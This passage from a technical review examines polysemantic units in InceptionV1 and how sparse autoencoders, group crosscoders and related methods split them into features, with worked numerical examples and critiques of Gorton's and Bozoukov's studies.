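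The curve detector 3b:379 shows why weak responses are difficult to classify. Many of its weak responses come from faint or imperfect curves. Broden has no label for curves, so a method based on it might describe the strongest activations as clocks and the weaker ones as a mixture of colours. Such a method would probably classify one of the best-tested clean units in the network as polysemantic. A weak response should count as a second meaning only if something unrelated reliably causes it.

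The problem of vocabulary persists in recent work. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of the field, says that individual neurons often respond strongly to concepts that people see as unrelated. But it also defines concepts in a way that doesn't require them to have a natural description in human terms. Under that definition, human judgements of relatedness can't settle which units are mixed. An unnamed concept would at least have to predict responses to new images, as "tilted circle" does for 4a:406.

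Applying any of these percentages to InceptionV1 would be risky. Mu and Andreas studied the last convolutional layer of a ResNet-18 trained on scenes, and the nearest equivalent in InceptionV1 is mixed5b. Training on scenes tends to give more concepts a detector, which might make the ResNet's units look more interpretable. But ResNet-18 also uses batch normalization, which rescales activations during training. Bau and colleagues found that adding it to AlexNet seemed to reduce the number of interpretable units considerably, and they suspect that it lets the network rotate its axes more easily. The original InceptionV1 does not use batch normalization, so its units may be better aligned with features than those of ResNet-18.

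The figures are hardly a guide to early vision, because most of the concepts that Mu and Andreas found joined in one unit were objects and scenes, which are mostly too large to fit in the image patches that units in the first few layers respond to. Measuring how often early units are polysemantic would require a vocabulary of orientations, frequencies and contrasts, or a method that finds the components of a unit's response without predefined labels.

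## Sparse autoencoders applied to the early layers

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) splits a layer's activations into components without using a list of concepts. Gorton applied the method to the five layers of early vision in a short paper for a 2024 workshop at ICML, a machine-learning conference, and revised the paper that September. Several of the paper's examples are units that the Circuits researchers had labelled, or had tried and failed to label, so readers can compare the two interpretations of the same unit.

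### How the method works

At each position in the image, the activations of a layer's units form a list of numbers, *x*. An SAE approximates the list as a sum:

*x* ≈ *b* + Σ *f*ᵢ(*x*) · *d*ᵢ

Each *d*ᵢ is a direction, a fixed list with one number for every unit in the layer. The activation *f*ᵢ(*x*) is how much of that direction the sum contains at this position, and *b* is the same everywhere. A latent is a direction together with its activation. The sum also divides up the activation of any single unit *k*, with latent *i* contributing *f*ᵢ(*x*) times the *k*th number in *d*ᵢ.

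The encoder, which is the first half of the SAE, computes the activations:

*f*ᵢ(*x*) = ReLU( *e*ᵢ · *x* + *c*ᵢ )

Training sets the weights *e*ᵢ and the constant *c*ᵢ of each latent *i*, along with the directions. Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Monosemanticity*, used this design to split up the 512 units in one layer of a small language model. They preferred it to more powerful methods partly because those might recover features that the network itself cannot access. A unit of InceptionV1 also computes a weighted sum followed by ReLU, so a unit in the next layer could in principle compute any latent that an SAE can. An SAE learns only from the activations of its own layer, so its latents don't show whether any unit does this.

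If a layer stores more features than it has units, the dictionary needs more latents than the layer has units. But then there are endless ways to build the same *x* from the directions, and good reconstruction cannot decide between them. The training loss therefore has two terms:

loss = average over *x* of [ |*x* − *x̂*|² + λ Σ *f*ᵢ(*x*) · |*d*ᵢ| ]

Here *x̂* is the SAE's reconstruction of *x*, and |*d*ᵢ| is the length of the direction. The squared distance measures the reconstruction error. The other term, the L1 penalty, adds an amount proportional to the strength of each active latent, and λ sets the penalty's weight. Without the factor |*d*ᵢ|, training could halve every activation and double the length of every direction, which would halve the penalty and leave the reconstruction unchanged. Bricken and colleagues prevented this by fixing all the lengths at 1. Gorton used the version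 with the factor, which comes from Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024).

A higher λ gives fewer active latents and a worse reconstruction. On a one-layer language model, Anthropic found that raising λ from 2 to 10 cut the average number of active latents from about 100 to 20 and increased the normalized reconstruction error from 0.03 to 0.13.

### A unit with two components

An invented layer with two units shows how one unit's activation can separate. Suppose that a brightness gradient excites only the first unit, while a colour contrast excites both, in the ratio 3 to 4. Anyone who looks at the first unit alone will see it fire for both patterns and may call it polysemantic. An SAE can give the gradient the direction (1, 0) and the colour contrast the direction (0.6, 0.8), both of length 1, and compute

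- gradient latent = ReLU(first − 0.75 × second)
- colour latent = ReLU(1.25 × second)

| Pattern in the image | First unit | Second unit | Gradient latent | Colour latent | First unit's activation, divided |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 5 | 0 | 5 | 0 | 5 + 0 |
| Colour contrast | 3 | 4 | 0 | 5 | 0 + 3 |
| Both | 8 | 4 | 5 | 5 | 5 + 3 |

In the last row, the SAE divides the first unit's activation of 8 into 5 for the gradient and 3 for the colour contrast. It can do this only because the second unit's activation helps distinguish the patterns.

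Training finds these directions because of the L1 penalty. A dictionary that copied the two units would also reconstruct every row perfectly. But it would need activations of 3 and 4 for the colour contrast, giving a penalty of 7λ, compared with 5λ for the single colour latent.

The penalty also makes activations too small, a bias known as shrinkage. If a feature has strength *a* and its latent has the right direction, the loss is (*a* − *f*)² + λ*f*, which is smallest when *f* = *a* − λ/2. With λ = 1, a feature of strength 5 comes out as 4.5, and one weaker than 0.5 comes out as 0. *Improving Sparse Decomposition of Language Model Activations with Gated Sparse Autoencoders* (Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues) proposed a design that reduces shrinkage. In Anthropic's tests, that design and another that keeps only a fixed number of latents active both did clearly better than the standard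 L1 kind that Gorton used.

### What Gorton trained

Gorton took activations from ten positions in each ImageNet training image, about 12 million vectors per layer, and repeated them until each SAE had trained on 5 billion. Bricken and colleagues had found it important not to repeat data, but repetition is probably less of a problem here because these SAEs are small. One that expands 96 units to 768 latents has about 150,000 weights, far too few to memorize 12 million vectors. A feature that appears at only a few dozen of the sampled positions would still be hard to learn, however many times the data were repeated.

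Gorton sampled the ten positions with probability proportional to the overall size of their activations. Most positions in a photograph, such as plain background, produce small activations, and Gorton didn't want to spend computing time on them. The SAEs were therefore trained on relatively few positions where the whole layer responds weakly. The sample could still include weak responses from a single unit, because other units may fire strongly at the same position.

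| Layer | Units covered | Expansion | Latents | λ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| conv2d0 | 64 | 2× | 128 | 0.0000001 |
| conv2d1 | 64 | 4× | 256 | 0.000005 |
| conv2d2 | 192 | 4× | 768 | 0.000005 |
| mixed3a, 3×3 branch | 128 | 8× | 1,024 | 0.0000035 |
| mixed3b, 5×5 branch | 96 | 8× | 768 | 0.0000035 |

Each latent count is the number of units multiplied by the expansion factor given in the paper. These are the default settings, but at least one mixed3b dictionary must have been larger or numbered differently, because it has a latent numbered 1014.

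Gorton trained SAEs on only one branch each of mixed3a and mixed3b, partly to save computing time. Gorton reasoned that because these layers have so little room, each feature probably stays in the branch whose filter size suits it best. This is a sensible starting point for curves, since most curve detectors are in the 5×5 branch of mixed3b. But an SAE trained on one branch cannot find a feature that the network spreads over several. The five SAEs together cover 544 of the 1,056 early-vision units, or 52 per cent.

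Gorton used the software library Lucent, whose copy of InceptionV1 handled one normalization step slightly differently from the original. This changed the network's behaviour significantly, so Gorton corrected the step. Unit numbers in the paper therefore refer to the units that the Circuits researchers studied.

An SAE finds its latents without being given a vocabulary, but people still have to interpret them. Gorton did this mainly with feature visualization and dataset examples, the same tools used for units in the catalogue. To avoid judging a latent by its strongest responses alone, Gorton divided the range from zero to its maximum activation into ten equal intervals and drew photographs at random from each. A second stimulus that excites a latent to half its maximum would then have a fair chance of appearing among the photographs from the fifth or sixth interval.

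Such a display shows the range of responses but not how common each level is. If the number of activations halves with each interval, as it might for a unit like 3b:379, half of the latent's activations fall in the lowest interval and about one in a thousand in the highest. A latent could look clean in nine of the ten groups of photographs and still be unclear for about half of its activations.

### An unclassified unit in conv2d1

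The SAE results suggest an explanation for unit conv2d1:44, which had no label in the catalogue. Unit 3b:376 had a reasonable label but was less specific than the latents found in its place. Some of the new curve latents have no dedicated unit.

Gorton looked at unit conv2d1:44 because it is the unit most involved in conv2d1/f/196, a latent that responds fairly consistently to brightness gradients. The unit could not be classified in the catalogue, and Gorton thought it looked quite polysemantic. The SAE divides its activation among latents for brightness gradients at various orientations, colour contrast and complex Gabor patterns.

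This would explain why the labellers could not interpret it. They knew both colour contrast and complex Gabor patterns, but photographs with some of each, along with gradients in several directions, would have had no obvious theme.

It is less clear that conv2d1:44 is polysemantic. A gradient, an edge and a colour contrast are all changes from one side of a small patch to the other, so the unit could be a general detector of change, much like the boundary detectors in mixed3b. An SAE would probably split such a detector too. With 256 latents for 64 units, there are four latents per unit on average, and even a unit with one broad meaning will usually have several components. The number of components is poor evidence of polysemanticity, and someone still has to judge whether the components are related.

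It should be fairly easy to tell whether this unit is a general detector of change or a mixture, because a conv2d1 unit receives input from a patch only 11 pixels wide and has just 64 incoming weights, one for each unit in conv2d0. A general detector should respond about equally to changes in every direction and between any two colours. A mixture would have arbitrary-looking preferences, such as responding to gradients from left to right and contrasts of red with green, but not to gradients from top to bottom or contrasts of blue with yellow.

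### A boundary detector that prefers fur

Unit 3b:376 responds to boundaries, and more strongly to those with fur on one side. Gorton treats it as one of the more monosemantic units, and it hardly fits the definition of polysemantic in the glossary of *Zoom In*, because the edge of a furry animal is still a boundary. The SAE appears to split it into a general boundary detector, mixed3b/f/1014, and a detector of fur boundaries in the same orientation.

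When 3b:376 excites a unit in the next layer, a researcher can't tell from the weight alone whether the later unit uses the boundary or the fur. Separate latents for the two would let the researcher check the effect of each.

However, the L1 penalty alone can produce a latent like the fur detector. Suppose the layer stores two independent properties in perpendicular directions, and a furry edge has "boundary" at strength 3 and "fur" at strength 4. Describing it with one latent for each property incurs a penalty of 7λ, while a single latent for the combination incurs 5λ, as the colour latent did in the invented layer. If furry edges are common enough to be worth a latent, the penalty favours adding one, even though the network has no separate feature for them. Furry edges are very common in a set of photographs where a large share show dogs.

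Bricken and colleagues ran into the same puzzle in their language model. Hundreds of their latents each detected the word "the" in one kind of text, such as physics or mathematics. They thought the sparsity penalty might be too strong, but also that the model probably does store some combinations as separate features. They added that there may be no correct number of features, since larger dictionaries keep dividing broad latents into narrower ones.

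The split of 3b:376 is evidence that the layer distinguishes furry boundaries from others. It is weaker evidence that the unit should be divided into the features "furry boundary" and "boundary in general".

### Curves at the missing orientations

The ten curve detectors in mixed3b leave gaps in the circle of orientations. Gorton repeated the Circuits researchers' drawn-curve experiments on the SAE's curve latents, varying orientation and radius and measuring responses in standard deviations. Some latents closely matched the known units. Others responded most to orientations in the gaps, filling several of them.

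This is the best-supported of the early-vision results. Each drawing has a known orientation, so measurement can show whether the latents respond to orientations in the gaps, whereas the claim about conv2d1:44 depends on someone's reading of photographs and optimized images. As with the original units, drawings of curves cannot show that a latent responds to nothing else. The result supports Olah's suspicion that a layer may hold hidden features.

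How surprising the new latents are depends on what counts as a feature. Orientation is continuous, and a weighted sum of two neighbouring curve detectors prefers an orientation between theirs. Suppose one unit responds with strength cos(θ) to a curve at orientation θ, and another with cos(θ − 60°), with negative values set to zero. Their sum is 1.5 at either unit's preferred orientation and 1.73 halfway between them. Subtracting 1.4 and applying ReLU gives a detector that responds only within about 36 degrees of the midpoint. It detects curves at an orientation that has no unit, but it contains no information beyond what the two units already provide.

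The actual latents may well use more than the neighbouring curve detectors. The double curve detectors are obvious candidates, because one of them combined with other units could supply a missing orientation. One could test this by setting every unit outside the ten curve detectors to zero, running the encoder again and checking whether the latents in the gaps still respond.

*Group Crosscoders for Mechanistic Analysis of Symmetry* (Gorton, 2024), a paper from later the same year, mentions evidence that the curve latents form a manifold, a continuous family of directions that changes smoothly as the curve rotates. If so, mixed3b may have no definite number of curve features, since the ten units and the latents mark different directions within the same continuous family.

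Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025), in *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, trained SAEs of different sizes on points around a circle, a simple example of a continuous family. With 4, 8 or 24 latents, each latent covered its own arc, and the arcs became narrower as the number grew. The larger SAEs had a slightly lower loss, so a big dictionary can use many latents on one continuous family. If this happens with curves, the number of curve latents reflects the size of the dictionary as much as anything in the network. But when the points also varied in their distance from the centre, as features that vary in strength do, extra latents soon stopped helping, and an SAE needed only about two for each dimension of the family. Michaud and colleagues consider this second case more realistic but leave open which one applies to real networks.

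They also trained an SAE with 7,680 latents on mixed3b. A meaningful fraction of its latents pointed in almost the same direction as another latent. These could be narrow slices of a continuous family, or they could be duplicates, which an L1 penalty does little to prevent. Two identical latents that each take half of an activation of 6 add 3λ + 3λ to the penalty, the same as one latent that takes all of it. Anyone counting new curve detectors would therefore first need to check that they differ from one another.

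The new latents can still be correct and useful. Having a curve detector at every orientation helps someone tracing how the network builds a circle detector, for example, whether or not the network has a definite number of them. But filling a gap in a continuous family is a smaller discovery than finding a new kind of feature would be.

### The double curve detector 3b:359

Gorton's most striking example of a polysemantic unit that an SAE can split is 3b:359, which responds to curves at two orientations. (One caption in the paper gives its number as 349, apparently a misprint.)

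The SAE split the unit mainly into three latents. Two were ordinary curve detectors, one for each orientation. The third was another double curve detector, which would have been unnecessary if the separation had been complete.

Gorton suspected that the third latent was a failure of the SAE and tested this by training two more SAEs with higher L1 penalties. As the penalty rose, the double latent's maximum activation fell and those of the two single-curve latents increased.

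The growth of the other two latents is more informative than the decline of the double latent. A higher penalty shrinks activations in general, which could explain the decline by itself. The other two latents grew despite this shrinkage, so they must have taken over some of what the double latent had been reconstructing.

But such a shift doesn't show that the double latent was a mistake. Suppose a curve at one orientation excites 3b:359 with strength 3 and a second unit with strength 4, while a curve at another orientation excites 3b:359 with strength 3 and a third unit with strength 4. An SAE could use one latent for 3b:359 and one for each of the other units, with a sparsity penalty of 7λ per curve. Or it could use one latent for each orientation, with a penalty of 5λ. Raising λ favors the second arrangement, even if the network had some use for a feature that means "a curve at either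 of these angles".

If both curves excited only 3b:359 in the 5×5 branch, they would produce identical lists of activations, and no SAE could separate them. The successful split therefore shows that the branch as a whole carries the information that 3b:359 loses. This fits superposition well, since the unit is ambiguous by itself but not in combination with others, and it supports counting 3b:359 as two features sharing a unit.

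The outgoing weights would be a useful further check because they don't depend on the penalty. If later units combine 3b:359 with other curve units to respond to only one of its orientations, the network uses the two curves as different features. A later unit that responds the same way to both would be a reason to keep the double latent.

### Examples and frequencies

Gorton calls the paper "a very early report" and describes its results as examples. Gorton had the impression that they reflect a general trend, but doesn't try to establish this systematically. With the default settings, the five dictionaries contain almost 3,000 latents, and the paper illustrates one from each layer, a selection of curve latents and the components of a few units. Critics objected to favourable examples in the Circuits essays, and the same objection applies here, although Gorton is open about this limitation.

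The paper therefore gives no figure for how many early units are polysemantic. A survey would have to draw units at random, list the main components of each, and decide whether those components are related. The examples suggest that the last step would be the hardest. Only 3b:359 divides into parts that most people would call separate features, and even those are both curves. The parts of 3b:376 are closely related, and those of conv2d1:44 could be judged related or unrelated. None of the examples resembles the mixture in 4e:55, as one would expect so early in the network.

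It would also help to know how monosemantic the latents are, since replacing one polysemantic unit with three polysemantic latents would be no improvement. Bricken and colleagues checked this in their language model by scoring a random sample of latents for how consistently they fit a description, at both weak and strong activations. For InceptionV1, *Uncovering Branch specialization in InceptionV1 using k sparse autoencoders* (2025) still lists viewing all the latents at once and interpreting them automatically as future work.

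## Sparse autoencoders applied to whole and later layers

Gorton trained the SAEs for mixed3a and mixed3b on one branch each, assuming that a feature stays in the branch whose filter size suits it best. In an appendix to the September 2024 revision, Gorton tested this assumption by training SAEs on all 480 units of mixed3b and measuring how much of each latent lies on the 96 units of the 5×5 branch. The share ranged from almost nothing to about 80 per cent, and many latents seemed to be spread over several branches.

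### How the share works

Let *d*(*k*) be the number for unit *k* in a latent's direction. Gorton leaves out the negative numbers and compares the norm of the rest on the 5×5 branch with their norm over the whole layer. If "norm" has its usual meaning of length, then

share = √( Σ *d*(*k*)² over 5×5 units ) / √( Σ *d*(*k*)² over all units ), counting only positive *d*(*k*)

Suppose a latent has weights of 0.6 and 0.8 on two 5×5 units, 0.75 on a 3×3 unit and −0.5 on a pooling unit. The calculation leaves out the negative weight, so the 5×5 units' share is 1/1.25, or 80 per cent. Without the square roots, it would be 64 per cent.

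The choice of formula matters for intermediate values. The 5×5 branch has 20 per cent of the layer's units, so a latent with the same weight on every unit would have a share of 20 per cent without the square roots and 45 per cent with them. A share of 50 per cent could therefore mean strong concentration or hardly any. Gorton describes the calculation only briefly, and says it isn't clear what share should count as concentrated.

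The latents with the highest shares were disproportionately curve detectors. Gorton's original assumption therefore worked best for the curve family, the paper's main subject, and much less well for the rest of the layer.

Single-branch dictionaries miss features because the SAE receives only part of the layer's activations. Suppose two features each activate the same 5×5 unit at 3, but one also activates a 3×3 unit and the other a pooling unit. An SAE trained on the 5×5 branch gets identical activations for both, so it has to give them the same latent. That latent would look polysemantic even though the whole layer distinguishes the features. Gorton calls this cross-branch superposition and says that the published latents are still valid but that others remain hidden because of it. It might also help explain the double curve latent left over from 3b:359, if other branches carry some of the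 information that separates the two orientations.

The 80 per cent maximum also implies that no latent in this dictionary, not even a curve latent, is a copy of a single 5×5 unit, since a copy would have a share of 100 per cent. But this doesn't show that the curve detectors are impure. Suppose a curve always excites a curve detector in the 5×5 branch to 4 and a boundary detector in the 3×3 branch to 3. The sparsity penalty favours one latent for both, with the direction (0.8, 0.6) and a share of 80 per cent. Both units could still be pure, because a curved edge is also a boundary.

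In Gorton's preliminary SAEs for two later layers, the shares in mixed4e looked similar to those in mixed3b. In mixed5b, a small fraction of latents were very concentrated on the 5×5 branch, and most were more spread out.

### The last layer, mixed5b

The Circuits researchers could make little sense of the collages that feature visualization produced for mixed5b. In a 2024 comment on the LessWrong post *a list of 45 mech interp project ideas from apollo research*, Gorton reported having trained SAEs on every layer of InceptionV1. Gorton wrote that the latents looked good throughout and included "interpretable, monosemantic features in the final layer", which Gorton believed nobody had found before.

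Gorton published a blog post about mixed5b later that year. According to *Uncovering Branch specialization in InceptionV1 using k sparse autoencoders*, the post showed that an SAE can recover interpretable latents from the layer's polysemantic units, and it traced a circuit from mixed5a to mixed5b.

If these latents are as clean as Gorton thought, the collages come from how the layer distributes its features over units, not from a lack of understandable features. This would be important for the whole network, because mixed5b has more units than any other layer. But it depends on Gorton's judgement alone, and the later papers that cite the post give no figure for how many of the latents are interpretable.

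Latents also make it possible in principle to trace circuits through mixed units. Olah and colleagues' definition of a circuit already allowed its parts to be directions instead of units. SAEs estimate the numbers that were missing from the sum over pairs of units. A latent's direction shows how strongly each unit carries it, and the encoder weights of a latent in the next layer show how each unit in that layer contributes to it. The sum still ignores the ReLU between the layers, and the circuit omits anything the SAEs fail to reconstruct.

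### The middle layers, mixed4a to mixed4e

Unit 4e:55 and the dog detectors with a car signal are in the network's middle layers. Matthew Bozoukov trained SAEs on these layers for *Uncovering Branch specialization in InceptionV1 using k sparse autoencoders*, a five-page paper for a 2025 workshop at CVPR, a computer-vision conference. He trained each SAE on a whole layer, following Gorton's finding about branches.

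His SAEs use a TopK rule in place of the sparsity penalty:

*z* = TopK( *E*(*x* − *b*) + *c* ), *x̂* = *Dz* + *b*

The encoder *E* computes a number for every latent, and TopK keeps the *k* largest and sets the others to zero. Bozoukov used *k* = 32 for every SAE. Training no longer includes a penalty on the size of the activations, which would shrink them. But the SAE uses the same number of latents for a patch of plain fur as for a crowded street.

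Bozoukov was also concerned about dead latents, which never activate and so waste space in the dictionary. He cited an SAE for a language model in which only 12 million of 34 million latents were alive. To avoid dead latents, he tied the encoder and decoder weights, so each latent uses the same direction to encode the layer's activations and to reconstruct them.

Tied weights can cause false activations when directions overlap. In the invented layer described earlier, a brightness gradient has the direction (1, 0) and a colour contrast has (0.6, 0.8). A colour contrast of strength 5 sets the units to (3, 4). With tied weights, the gradient latent comes out at 3 and the colour latent at 5. If *k* is 1, TopK removes the false gradient. If *k* is 2, both latents survive, and the reconstruction is (6, 4) instead of (3, 4). Training can reduce such errors by adjusting the constants *c*, but they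 can still occur at positions with fewer than 32 features present. Some weak activations in these SAEs may therefore come from overlap with other latents, which would make the latents look less pure than they are. Another commenter on *a list of 45 mech interp project ideas from apollo research* reported that starting training with matching weights is enough to greatly reduce the number of dead latents.

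Each dictionary has 16 times as many latents as the layer has units, and each SAE was trained on about a billion activation vectors. Bozoukov took these from the ten positions in each image where the layer responded most strongly, about 5 per cent of the 196 positions in a mixed4 layer. The SAEs were therefore trained much less on moderate responses than Gorton's, whose training vectors could come from any position. If the strongest responses often fall on animals' heads, this selection would also bias the dictionaries towards animals.

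| Layer | Latents | 5×5 units | Share if spread evenly | Latents concentrated on the 5×5 branch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| mixed4a | 8,192 | 48 | 31% | Complex geometric shapes |
| mixed4b | 8,192 | 64 | 35% | Animals in particular poses or orientations |
| mixed4c | 8,192 | 64 | 35% | Some poses, some general animal features |
| mixed4d | 8,448 | 64 | 35% | Particular species and parts of animals |
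| mixed4e | 13,312 | 128 | 39% | Particular species |

The last column gives Bozoukov's descriptions. The branch sizes come from Szegedy and colleagues, and the even shares follow from those sizes if the share is a ratio of lengths. Bozoukov also found that colour latents in mixed4d lie largely on the 1×1 branch, which makes sense because a colour has no shape for a wider filter to detect.

The evidence for specialization looks weaker when compared with the even shares, which are the shares a latent would have with equal weights on every unit. Bozoukov calls one mixed4c latent specialized because about 40 per cent of its norm is on the 5×5 branch, but the even share there is 35 per cent. The latents for animal parts in mixed4d are more convincing, with shares mostly between 40 and 60 per cent. But a share of 50 per cent by length is a quarter of the squared weight, so it doesn't show that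 a latent depends mainly on 5×5 units. If Bozoukov calculated his percentages from squared lengths instead, the even share in mixed4c would be 12.5 per cent and his case would be much stronger.

Bozoukov also reports latents for animals on the left or right side of the picture, but these descriptions need care. The network applies the same weights at every position, so a latent has little direct information about its position in the picture, apart from what it gets from the picture's edges. It can easily detect an animal to the left of its own position. Photographs that strongly activate such a latent might well have the animal on the left, so a labeller could mistake position relative to the latent for position in the picture.

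Bozoukov's example circuit begins with two mixed4b latents, one for animals facing left and one for animals facing right. Both feed a mixed4c latent for animal faces, which feeds three mixed4d latents, one for dogs with fluffy white fur and two for dogs' legs. The first step resembles the dog-head circuit in *Zoom In*.

To trace connections, Bozoukov removed the activation vector most related to a latent, found the vector in the next layer that changed most, and looked for the latent closest to it in direction. Unlike reading weights, this method measures an effect in the running network. But the removed vector contains everything the layer represents at that position, including other latents. A photograph of a dog's face usually also has signs of fur and legs nearby, so the effect on a leg latent may not come from the face latent. The paper also describes the middle latent in two ways, as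 a detector of animal faces and as a detector of animals near the bottom of the image.

Bozoukov says he offers examples of a general trend, not a full taxonomy. The examples support the view that the middle layers contain many understandable features. They provide little evidence about how many units are polysemantic, because the study starts from latents and doesn't divide any particular unit into components.

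### Families recovered from rotated images

Researchers can check latents against the early-vision families, an existing classification. Gorton did this in October 2024 with a group crosscoder, an SAE variant that learns how the layer's activations change when the image is rotated.

For each image, Gorton made 16 rotated versions, 22.5 degrees apart, and the mirror image of each. At corresponding points in the 32 versions, mixed3b produces 32 lists of 480 activations, or 15,360 numbers. The crosscoder has to predict all of them from the 480 activations for the original image:

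*f* = ReLU( *W*ₑ*x*₀ + *b*ₑ ), *x̂* = *W*_d *f* + *b*_d

Each latent's direction therefore has 32 blocks of numbers, one for each version of the image. A latent for an upward curve has upward-curve units in its first block and units for other orientations in later blocks.

This makes it easy to tell when two latents detect the same shape at different angles. In a simplified case with four rotations, one latent might have the blocks (*p*, *q*, *r*, *s*) and another (*q*, *r*, *s*, *p*). They may have nothing in common when compared directly, but moving the second latent's blocks along by one place makes them identical. Gorton tried every rotation and reflection for each pair of latents and took the highest similarity, then mapped the latents with a program called UMAP, which places similar items near one another.

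The map has distinct clusters that largely correspond to the hand-made families, and some are ordered internally. For example, a cluster Gorton labelled "divots and corners" runs from curved shapes to angular ones. The blocks also show each latent's symmetry. A curve latent matches itself only after a full turn, while a line latent also matches after half a turn.

The crosscoder was trained without family names, so the gaps between clusters are evidence that at least some of the divisions between the catalogue's ad hoc families come from the network.

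Part of the result follows from the method, which counts rotated copies as similar and so guarantees that curves at different angles end up together, provided the layer treats them alike. Gorton compared the clusters with the families by eye and did not measure how many latents fall into the expected cluster. The families were much harder to tell apart on a map of latents from a standard SAE, but Gorton made that map with ordinary similarity, which does not allow for rotation. Some of the improvement may therefore come from the similarity measure and not from the crosscoder. Gorton had earlier devised a rotation-aware comparison for standard SAEs, which could settle this, but did not publish its results.

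Even a perfect match would not show that the catalogue's units are pure. The clusters contain latents, and a family of curve latents can be clean even though units such as 3b:359 respond to two of its members. A perfect match also would not show that the labellers put every unit in the right family.

Group crosscoders might be good at dividing such units, though. Suppose one latent represented both of the curves that excite 3b:359. When the image is rotated, the two curves end up at different orientations and excite different sets of units. The latent would have to predict a mixture of both sets, and would be wrong whichever curve was present. An ordinary SAE doesn't reconstruct activations for rotated images, so it avoids this error. Gorton doesn't report what happens to 3b:359 in the crosscoder.

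Gorton describes the representations in mixed5b as higher-level and cleaner than those in mixed3b, but says that the boundaries between families of SAE latents are "a lot fuzzier". This may be partly because rotation is less helpful for telling families apart, since dogs and cars in photographs are nearly always upright.

### One continuous curve feature

Recent work goes further and treats all the curve detectors as readings of one feature. Fel, Jacobs and colleagues (2026), in *Structuring Sparsity*, proposed block-sparse featurizers, which replace single directions with small groups of them. Each block is either off or on, and when it is on, its coordinates can take any values:

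*x* ≈ Σ *z*_g *D*_g, summed over the active blocks *g*

An SAE needs several latents to cover curves at all orientations. A block can represent the presence of a curve by being active, and the curve's orientation by the values of the block's coordinates. Fel and colleagues applied this method to InceptionV1 and concluded that the curve-detector units all read from one continuous manifold. They also report additional Fourier modes, components that go through two or more cycles while the curve turns once.

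These modes offer another possible explanation for double curve detectors. If θ is the curve's orientation, any weighted sum of cos θ and sin θ has a single peak, so a unit that uses only these components prefers one orientation. A component such as cos 2θ has two peaks, so a unit that weights it heavily could respond to two orientations while depending only on the curve. 3b:359 might therefore be responding to one feature in an unusual way, whereas the SAE results suggested that two features share the unit. Whether it is polysemantic would then depend on whether one counts curves or orientations as the features. This explanation doesn't extend to 4e:55, since nobody has proposed a continuous path from cats to cars.

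Continuous features also make SAE latents in later layers harder to interpret. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (2026) reports that SAEs often split a manifold into latents that act like localized detectors, some too narrow and some redundant. An animal's pose varies continuously, so Bozoukov's latents for animals in different poses may be pieces of a few larger features.

These pieces could also take up latents that would otherwise represent other features. Michaud and colleagues simulated an SAE in which the most common feature was continuous and all the others were discrete. When extra latents kept improving the fit to the continuous feature, an SAE with 100 million latents learned only 3 million features. Michaud and colleagues don't know whether real SAEs behave this way, but if so, a dictionary for mixed4d could have hundreds of latents for dogs in different poses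 and none for a rarer object that activates the same units.

### Units 4e:55 and the dog detectors

No published study appears to have used an SAE to decompose 4e:55 or the three dog detectors that carry a car signal (4d:241, 4d:277 and 4d:417), even though these are the network's most famous polysemantic units. Gorton and Bozoukov both trained SAEs on mixed4e, and Bozoukov also trained one on mixed4d, but neither paper lists the components of these units.

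For 4e:55, an SAE would probably find separate latents for cat faces, cat legs and car fronts. But cats and cars excite different units elsewhere in mixed4e, so an SAE trained on the whole layer would probably separate them even if 4e:55 itself detected a layout that they share. The latents would only confirm that the layer distinguishes cats from cars. Researchers would still have to test the unit on drawings and altered photographs to find out what drives it.

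An SAE would be more useful for the dog detectors. If mixed4d stores cars in superposition, the SAE's dictionary should contain a car latent with positive weights on those three units and no dominant unit. Researchers could then subtract that latent's contribution from the whole layer and measure how much worse the network becomes at recognizing cars. Restoring the contribution only in the dog detectors would show how much of the loss comes from them. If restoring it made no difference, the car signal in those units would probably be a by-product.

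## Checks on the sparse-autoencoder results

An SAE divides a layer's activations into components whatever the layer contains, so the components reported for units such as conv2d1:44 need independent support. The best support would be a different method splitting the same unit in the same way. Researchers have developed several other methods for splitting units, but have tested them mostly on other networks.

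### Splitting a unit without an SAE

One approach is to group similar activations and look for what each group has in common. *Interpreting Neural Networks through the Polytope Lens* proposes grouping them by which units are on. These on/off patterns divide the possible activations into regions called polytopes. Within each polytope, no ReLU switches between on and off, so the network's output is a fixed weighted sum of its inputs plus a constant.

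For example, suppose a layer receives two numbers, *a* and *b*, and has the units ReLU(*a* − *b*) and ReLU(*b* − 1). The inputs (3, 2) and (5, 2) both switch on both units, so they fall in the same region. The input (1, 2) switches off the first unit, so a small change to *a* has no effect. Images with similar patterns of active units go through similar computations, so they probably have similar meanings for the network.

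The paper's examples of groups based on these patterns come from GPT-2, a language model. For InceptionV1, the paper groups the activations themselves, taken at one position from the 1×1 branch of mixed4c. Most groups had a single theme, such as a particular kind of animal. But the clustering program leaves out activations that don't belong to a dense group. The groups also describe the whole branch, so they don't show which different things any one unit responds to.

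The same paper also used non-negative matrix factorization, an older method that writes activations as sums of directions. The directions it found looked largely monosemantic in both networks, although many single units looked mixed. This supports the view that directions can be cleaner than units, and the method does not use the SAE's L1 penalty.

The paper used a PyTorch copy of InceptionV1 with batch normalization, which the original lacks, so its unit numbers don't match those in the Circuits articles. The paper's example of a mixed unit is unit 233 in mixed5a, which responds to dog noses, metal poles and possibly boats.

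In *Disentangling Neuron Representations with Concept Vectors*, O'Mahony, Andrearczyk and colleagues (2023) take the 100 images that most activate a given unit. They average each image's activations over the grid, which gives a list with one number for every unit in the layer. They then group images whose lists are close together, discard outliers and groups of fewer than five images, and average the lists in each remaining group. They scale each average to length 1 and call the resulting direction a concept vector.

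A test applied the method to a layer of 2,048 units near the end of InceptionV3, a later network with a different design. Unit 35 in that layer responds to apples and to sports scenes, and the method found a direction for each. Feature visualization of the first direction produced round shapes with a hollow for the stem, while the second produced large green squares like playing fields. Three of the top images had a third theme, a net-like pattern, but these were too few for the method to keep. It kept only 52 of the 100 images, so the results look tidy partly because of what it discards, and rare meanings are the most likely to be lost.

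O'Mahony and colleagues also tested the concepts from the layer's first eight units on eight people, who always picked out the image that belonged to a different concept. Using the first eight units avoided selecting favourable cases. But the test shows only that the groups of images look different to people, and a unit may not respond to that difference. Their method, like an SAE trained on the whole layer, would separate cats from cars even if 4e:55 responded to a layout common to both.

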